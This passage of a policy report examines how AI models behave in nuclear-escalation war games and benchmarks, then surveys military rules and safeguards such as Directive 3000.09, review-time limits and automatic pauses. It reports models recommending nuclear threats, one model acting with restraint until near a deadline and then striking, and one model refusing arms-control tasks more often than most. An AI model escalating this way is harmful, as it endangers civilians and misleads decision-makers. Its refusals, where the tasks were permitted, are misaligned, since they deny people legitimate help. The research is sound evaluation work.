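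The side with the higher number gained territory roughly in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Each action at or above the lowest nuclear step also carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that pushed it one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

| Model | Limited nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | Full nuclear war |
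|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 95 percent of games. This widely repeated figure counts every step numbered 450 or above, including two that are threats. Payne ranks a threat to destroy cities (850) above a nuclear strike on a military target (450), so a game could count towards the 95 percent without anyone firing a weapon.

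The three cases of full nuclear war also differ in whether the model intended it. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme action short of that, and an accident in the game raised it to 1,000, the value for full nuclear war. One of those actions was a final nuclear warning, and the other was several tactical strikes that GPT-5.2 described as "strictly limited to military targets".

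Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times.

### What the deadlines changed

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had a stated deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of limited nuclear use in 17 percent of its games and never beat either of the other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six out of eight. Claude won less often with a deadline, taking two games out of six compared with six out of six without one.

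In one game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, and its rival, Gemini, came to predict that it would continue to do so. On turn 19 of 20, GPT-5.2 ordered tactical strikes, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. Gemini had predicted an all-out conventional attack. Tests that used only open-ended crises would have made GPT-5.2 look too cautious.

This is the closest these studies come to evidence about time pressure, but Payne concedes that the scenarios' stories varied along with their deadlines. In one scenario, the models learned that striking first would probably let them survive, while hesitating risked annihilation. In another, they read that "all options must be considered" because defeat meant the end of their state. GPT-5.2 also escalated in a dispute over mining rights, where its survival was not at stake. But whoever held more territory at the deadline took everything,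 so a losing side gained nothing by holding back.

The deadlines were also measured in turns, not seconds, and the rules did not give a model less time to think on the last turn than on the first. Payne therefore tested what happens when a leader is running out of chances to win, not when a leader has four minutes to check a radar report.

The scoring also matters, because a concession lost territory by rule and a side could win if it alone launched a full nuclear attack. Real leaders would expect the survivors to retaliate, and would have to live in what was left. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls the study thoughtful and more careful than its headlines, but objects to two readings of it: that AI in military systems is bound to open dangerous new routes to escalation, and that AI can now run war games cheaply on a large scale.

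### Eight models and 151 scenarios

In August 2026 Jensen and colleagues, a team from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, published a much larger test that did not use a game. They wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about nuclear escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 answers.

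In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of each model's recommendations, and Claude never recommended it.

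The nuclear share depended heavily on which country the models advised. Averaged over the models, it was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. The differences between countries may partly reflect real policy, since some states threaten early nuclear use and China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

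Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

Nobody has put the same questions to human experts, so we cannot tell whether 23 percent is high. The fixed options may also have led the models to choose answers they would not have written themselves. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it 19 percent of the time. The alternatives the models gave mostly combined the listed options or added conditions to them.

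### Why the same question should get the same answer

The five answers about the same crisis all matched on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

Averages hide this. Take two hypothetical models that each recommend a nuclear threat in 20 percent of answers. The first does so every time in 20 scenarios out of 100 and never in the other 80. The second does so one time in five in every scenario. Testers can list the first model's 20 scenarios, look for what they have in common and warn its users. They can't make such a list for the second. If five officers put the same question to the second model, the chance that at least one of them gets a nuclear recommendation is

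$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

If two headquarters consult the model about the same crisis, 32 percent of the time one will get an answer that crosses the nuclear line and the other will not. An officer who already favours a threat can also keep asking until the model recommends one, then show colleagues only that answer.

DeepSeek comes closest to the second model. It gave consistent answers on 25 percent of escalation prompts, and 78 percent of its nuclear answers came on prompts where it also gave non-nuclear answers. Gemini was the most consistent, on 72 percent of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

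Some of the inconsistency arose because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time and used a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. A lower setting would have made the answers more alike, but users would then have been less likely to notice that the model was close to giving a different one.

### Two studies that found more restraint

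Six months before his nuclear game appeared, Payne published a test in which models almost never escalated. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models a naval crisis, a border dispute and a disrupted trade route. They could negotiate for a certain gain of 0.5 points, match the rival's move for a 50 percent chance of 1 point, or escalate for a 25 percent chance of 2 points. On average, all three were worth the same:

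$$1 \times 0.5 = 0.5 \times 1 = 0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$$

The models escalated in one of about 720 valid answers. They took more risk when the text presented the crisis as a loss. In the naval crisis, 75 percent of answers matched the rival's move when the model was losing ground, compared with 45 percent when it stood to gain. But they stopped at the middle option. In a sports match with the same arithmetic, they chose the all-out attack 86 percent of the time when their team was behind. The models also escalated more often when Payne put the border dispute in French, in about 5 percent of answers.

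In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried to make a model less aggressive without retraining it. They had Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, play all eight countries in Rivera's 14-day game, ten times for each change they tested. Each action had a score, from −2 for a move such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Telling the model to write down ways to reduce risk before it acted cut the score by 57 percent. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent.

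With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions fell to zero from 0.08 per country per game, or about six across all ten games. This is encouraging, but the numbers are too small to show much. The countries still escalated over the 14 days, though less than before. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, and a model that never responds to an invasion would also score well. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model in one game is thin evidence for that.

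### Why the results disagree

Part of the gap is a matter of counting. Payne's headline figure is a share of games, and the benchmark's is a share of answers. An average game in the nuclear simulation lasted nearly 16 turns, with two decisions on each, or about 31 decisions. If every decision carried an independent 10 percent chance of a nuclear step, then

$$1 - 0.9^{31} \approx 0.96$$

so 96 percent of games would contain at least one. A modest rate per decision is enough to produce an alarming rate per game.

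Payne's models chose nuclear-level actions, which include alerts and threats, 268 times, or in about 41 percent of all their choices. This is well above the benchmark's 8 to 23 percent, but much closer to it than 95 percent is.

| Study | Format | What the set-up favoured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payne, 2025** | One decision, three options | Nothing: all options had equal value | Escalated in 1 of about 720 answers |
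| **Jensen and colleagues** | One decision, five options | Nothing: no score | Nuclear threat or use in 8–23% of answers |
| **Payne, 2026** | Up to 40 turns against a rival | The more escalatory side | Nuclear-level action in about 41% of choices |

The use of newer models can't explain the whole difference, because Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both of Payne's studies. In the 2025 study it could negotiate and be sure of a gain, while in the 2026 study a concession gave territory to a rival that had often just attacked. The 2025 test also had no nuclear option and no second turn, so no model had to decide what to do after its first response failed.

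Instructions can make a model more or less likely to escalate. Mistral-7B escalated less when it was asked to think about de-escalation, while a sentence about national survival made DeepSeek more likely to threaten nuclear war. Thinking before acting isn't enough on its own to prevent escalation. Payne's nuclear game made every model assess the risk of miscalculation on every turn, and Claude sometimes wrote that it might be underestimating the danger just before it escalated. Elbaum and Panter's request to Mistral-7B may have worked better because it told the model what to look for.

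Because results vary between tests, a buyer who learns only that a model "passed an escalation test" knows very little without also knowing which options the model had, how its choices were scored, how the prompts were worded and how many times the test was repeated. The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models than the ones in these studies.

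### The experiment that is still missing

None of the model tests examined a system that an army uses. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare versions they questioned. A model in a headquarters also advises leaders, who can reject its proposals. If it proposes a nuclear threat in 15 percent of crises and leaders accept one such proposal in a hundred, they make the threat in 0.15 percent of crises. The 15 percent is close to the benchmark's figure, but nobody has measured how often leaders would accept such a proposal.

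War games with human players don't reproduce the stakes of real war. CSIS's players had long experience, but they were not wartime commanders, and their choices could not kill anyone or end their careers.

Most importantly, none of these studies isolated the effect of speed on a crisis. RAND saw fast systems cause escalation but had no slower game for comparison. NSI's five turns covered about 24 hours, so each represented nearly five hours, which is quick for diplomacy but very slow for missile defence. In Payne's study, the stakes varied along with the deadlines.

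A direct test would give the same crisis to four groups of teams. Two groups would have two hours for each decision and two would have ten minutes, and one group in each pair would have AI advice. If haste raised the share of teams that escalate from 20 to 40 percent, researchers would need about 80 teams per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between two groups, or about 320 teams for all four. The CSIS game had 29 players, and people with ten years in national security are hard to recruit.

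## Which rules and safeguards slow machines down, and do they work?

No experiment has yet shown how much slowing machines down would calm a crisis, so the case for doing so rests mostly on evidence from accidents, older weapons and tests of how people use advice. The written rules are weaker than their reputation suggests. The main American rule sets no minimum time for a decision and largely excludes software that only recommends targets.

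### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current public text of the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. It requires human judgment, realistic testing, and controls that let a trained operator switch the weapon off. A weapon must complete its attack within the area and time the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get a person's input before continuing.

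Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one.

It is hard to tell whether this review has ever stopped anything. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. Either no programme had met the criteria or officials had granted waivers. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Four years later the Pentagon would not discuss reviews of particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The rule may have discouraged companies from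 proposing weapons that would fail, but that would leave no public trace. The directive is also meant to help weapons into service. Klare (2023) thought the last revision clarified the review to make fielding easier.

### Why targeting software falls outside

The directive classifies a weapon by what it does after someone activates it. It covers a missile that homes in on a building, but not the program that put the building at the top of a target list, because the program doesn't launch anything. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this exemption rests on a mistaken belief that such software leaves human judgment intact. They want the directive to make one named person accountable for each attack that AI helped to propose, require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, preserve records of the software's reasoning, and subject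 the software to the same legal review as weapons.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and would treat the whole software kill chain as a weapon system. That change alone would not be enough, because an officer approves each of Maven's targets, so Maven would probably count as a semi-autonomous weapon and skip the senior review. The directive would also need a standard for what the officer has to do before approving a target.

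The law of armed conflict applies to decision support, since attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, even when software proposed it. But what is feasible depends partly on the time available. A headquarters that takes on more targets than its staff can check might say that further checks were not feasible, but a critic would answer that the headquarters chose to work at that pace.

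Congress's defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025 according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, including those not used in weapons. Such assessments could reveal a bad model before it enters service, but they don't give anyone more time to question the mistakes that even a good model makes.

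### What changed in 2026

The Pentagon's January AI strategy caused alarm partly because it left out the requirement for appropriate human judgment. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the memo "apparently" removed the requirement. But leaving it out of a strategy doesn't cancel the directive that contains it, and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, still described the requirement as established that summer.

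The larger change may come from a rewrite of the directive. President Trump ordered the rewrite on 5 June in a memorandum that also requires a review every year. It was due by 3 September, but the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what would protect troops and allies if the rewrite shortened testing or weakened commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policy, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change".

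The memorandum also limits suppliers' power to disable or alter AI systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. This would make it harder for another company to impose limits, as Anthropic tried to.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed firmer rules in its draft of the 2027 defence act. Liang reports that people would have to be able to supervise and stop AI systems that select targets, and the systems would have to record how they selected them. The Pentagon would log failures and near misses, and AI could not make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. None of the requirements Liang lists sets a minimum time for review. The office that would test the systems also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own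 policy.

In December 2026 the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill, so its provisions did not bind the Pentagon. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

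### NATO, China and the United Nations

NATO adopted principles for military AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its strategy in 2024. They are broader than the American directive because they cover AI in general, including decision support. They also call for people to be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. But they are much less specific than the directive, since they create no approval process for a particular weapon and leave enforcement to member states. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025.

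China has told the UN that it supports banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Under its 2022 proposal, a weapon counted as unacceptable only if it had all five listed features, one of which was that nobody could stop it once it had started. A weapon with an off switch would therefore fall outside the ban, even if people could rarely use the switch in time. China has no publicly known counterpart to Directive 3000.09.

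Most international statements about military AI are political promises.

| Rule or statement | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| **Additional Protocol I (1977)** | Binding on states that ratified it, including China but not the United States | Verify targets as far as feasible, and review new weapons for legality |
| **UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons** | Not binding | Work towards international limits |
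| **REAIM summit declarations** | Not binding | Use military AI responsibly |
| **American, British and French statement (2022)** | Not binding | Keep people in control of actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions |
| **US-Chinese statement (2024)** | Not binding | Keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |

Because the 2022 statement includes the word "informing", it could cover warning software as well as the launch order. The statement that Presidents Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 is narrower, since it concerns only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement, and neither includes inspections, so a rival has to trust that the commitments are being kept.

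In November 2025, 156 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN General Assembly committee, and five voted against it, including the United States and Russia. Diplomats have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, there is no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The talks resumed in Geneva in March 2026 and were due to report to a review conference in November. Even if the conference adopted a new protocol, it could not have been in force by early December, because a protocol takes effect six months after the 20th country ratifies it.

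REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI, has lost support. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, but the United States and China did not.

Verification would be difficult even if governments wanted a treaty. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Cold War agreement that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable test exists for AI. Two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting that lets one attack without approval, and an officer could change the setting after the inspectors leave. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that countries may have to begin with confidence-building measures, such as telling each other about their military AI research.

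### More time for each target

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and time-critical defences would be exempt. The rule is meant to stop people from approving attacks too quickly to have made a decision. The delay would matter little in most attacks but a lot in missile defence, where five seconds would be a sixth of the half-minute in the earlier example.

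The evidence for the five-second rule is thin. The group says that people can't understand a situation in under three seconds and gain little from more than seven, but its sources are a study of car drivers and a report on telling friend from foe in combat. A driver has to notice nearby cars, whereas a targeting officer may have to find out who is in a building. The rule might not have saved the British Tornado in 2003. The Patriot crew had less than ten seconds according to the group and about a minute according to other accounts, so it may well have had the required five. In the second shootdown, a five-second countdown with a cancel button could have helped, because the launchers fired as soon as they were ready. But the exemption for time-critical defences would probably have covered both batteries.

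How people use the time may matter more. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked about 200 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Those who had to make their own choice first or wait for the advice followed wrong advice less often than those who saw it immediately with an explanation, though they liked these designs least. Choosing ingredients is very different from fighting a war, but a headquarters could easily copy the method by having officers assess a building before they see the software's recommendation.

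For planned attacks, a cap on targets per reviewer is more useful than a few extra seconds. It addresses the drop in care that comes with a heavy workload. If $N$ targets a day each need $t$ minutes, the number of reviewers on duty must be at least

$$R = \frac{Nt}{1{,}440} = \frac{5{,}000 \times 15}{1{,}440} \approx 52.1$$

so a headquarters would need 53 reviewers at a time, or about 160 people in three shifts. Each target would wait 15 minutes, not days, because the reviewers work in parallel. The cost is mostly in skilled staff, who are scarce, and no public trial shows how many errors such a cap prevents. If the headquarters has only ten reviewers, the cap holds it to 960 targets a day.

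### Pausing when something looks wrong

An automatic pause stops a system after an unusual event, such as a sudden rise in rejected targets. It is meant to catch a fault before the system repeats it hundreds of times.

Such a pause depends on people noticing errors. Suppose the software is set to stop when reviewers reject 10 percent of its proposals. Normally 5 percent are wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of those, so they reject 4 percent of all proposals. A bad update then triples the errors to 15 percent. Careful reviewers who still catch 80 percent of errors reject 12 percent of proposals and trigger the pause, but hurried reviewers who catch only 40 percent reject 6 percent, and the system keeps running. Checking a random sample slowly would give a more reliable signal.

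Pauses can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading after steep falls. Traders rushed to sell before the halt, the market closed early twice in four days, and regulators dropped the rule. Commanders who expect their software to pause might similarly rush to launch strikes before it does. An enemy who learns what triggers the pause could use decoys to cause one just before an attack.

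How a system restarts matters as much as how it stops. Readying the Patriot launchers and allowing them to fire should have required separate orders.

### Limits on area and time

Limiting where and how long a weapon may search makes it less likely to encounter something its commander never considered. Suppose a drone may search 100 square kilometres, with two civilian lorries per square kilometre that resemble its target, and it mistakes 1 percent of these lorries for the target. If it examined all 200, it would make two mistakes on average. Limiting the search to 10 square kilometres would reduce the average to 0.2.

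These limits also let real targets escape. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour from the centre would leave the smaller circular search area in under three minutes and the larger one in about eight and a half. The limits work only if the drone can determine its position, which jamming can prevent.

Binding law on mines offers a precedent. A 1996 protocol requires at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must disable nearly all the rest within 120 days. The rule binds only countries that accepted it, but it shows that governments can agree on a time limit and a failure rate that engineers can test. Testing whether software chose the right target would be much harder.

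### Hotlines and separate nuclear networks

A hotline costs very little and lets one government tell another that a clash was an accident. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used its hotline to Moscow to explain why American aircraft were heading towards a damaged US ship, so that the Soviet Union would not mistake them for an attack. But a hotline works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

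A hotline can't stop a five-minute exchange between automated systems, because even a willing government can't answer fast enough. It is more useful if the systems pause first and give the two governments something to discuss.

Keeping nuclear command separate from other networks addresses a different danger, that a fault or an attack on ordinary military computers will look like the start of a nuclear war. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked other sensors and found nothing. The air force then built a separate site for tests. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused new false alarms, so separating tests from the live system had removed only one source of error.

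The military drawbacks are duplicate equipment and a less complete picture for commanders. The Pentagon has been moving towards closer integration. Its 2022 plan to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces made nuclear command and communications one of five lines of work, according to Fujimoto and Benz.

### Should commanders delegate in advance?

Two disasters in the Persian Gulf show why people disagree about delay. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun, which can fire automatically, was on standby. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards them.

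Supporters of advance delegation can point to the Stark, where a weapon with permission to fire might have saved lives. Kunertova shares this concern and advises NATO to delegate some authority in advance. Opponents answer that delegation removes the last chance to notice a mistake. The Vincennes complicates their case because a person made that decision and still got it wrong, despite having minutes to spare and accurate data on the ship's own system. A pause before firing therefore helps only if someone uses it to check the right information.

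In missile defence, the value of a pause depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky. Suppose each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting, and a battery has time for two shots if it fires at once but only one if the crew pauses. The pause raises the chance that a missile gets through from 9 to 30 percent. With nine enemy missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, as in Iraq in 2003, pausing would let through about

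$$9 \times (0.30 - 0.09) \approx 1.9$$

more. If the battery mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would make about four such mistakes, and a pause that caught half of them would save two aircraft. With 90 missiles and the same number of flights, the pause would still save two aircraft but let through 19 more missiles. Automatic fire therefore makes sense during a heavy attack and much less sense on a quiet day with crowded skies. A commander can delegate on that basis, with permission that expires after a few hours unless someone renews it.

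Offensive targeting rarely has such a deadline. In Iran, almost 9,000 of the 13,000 targets did not emerge during the fighting. A headquarters may want to hit many of those at once for surprise, but its staff can review them before the war begins. The school in Minab was a fixed site, so staff could have spent another day checking it without losing track of it.

Requiring a person's approval is hard to apply to attacks on mobile launchers, because a launcher may fire at a city during the wait. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that autonomy is most useful where jamming cuts a weapon off from its operators, but nobody can call the weapon back under those conditions. A commander could authorise attacks on launchers in an empty stretch of desert for the next six hours, but require a person's approval near a town. Permission to shoot down missiles should not automatically include permission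 to attack their launchers in another country, because attacking the launchers is more likely to widen the war.
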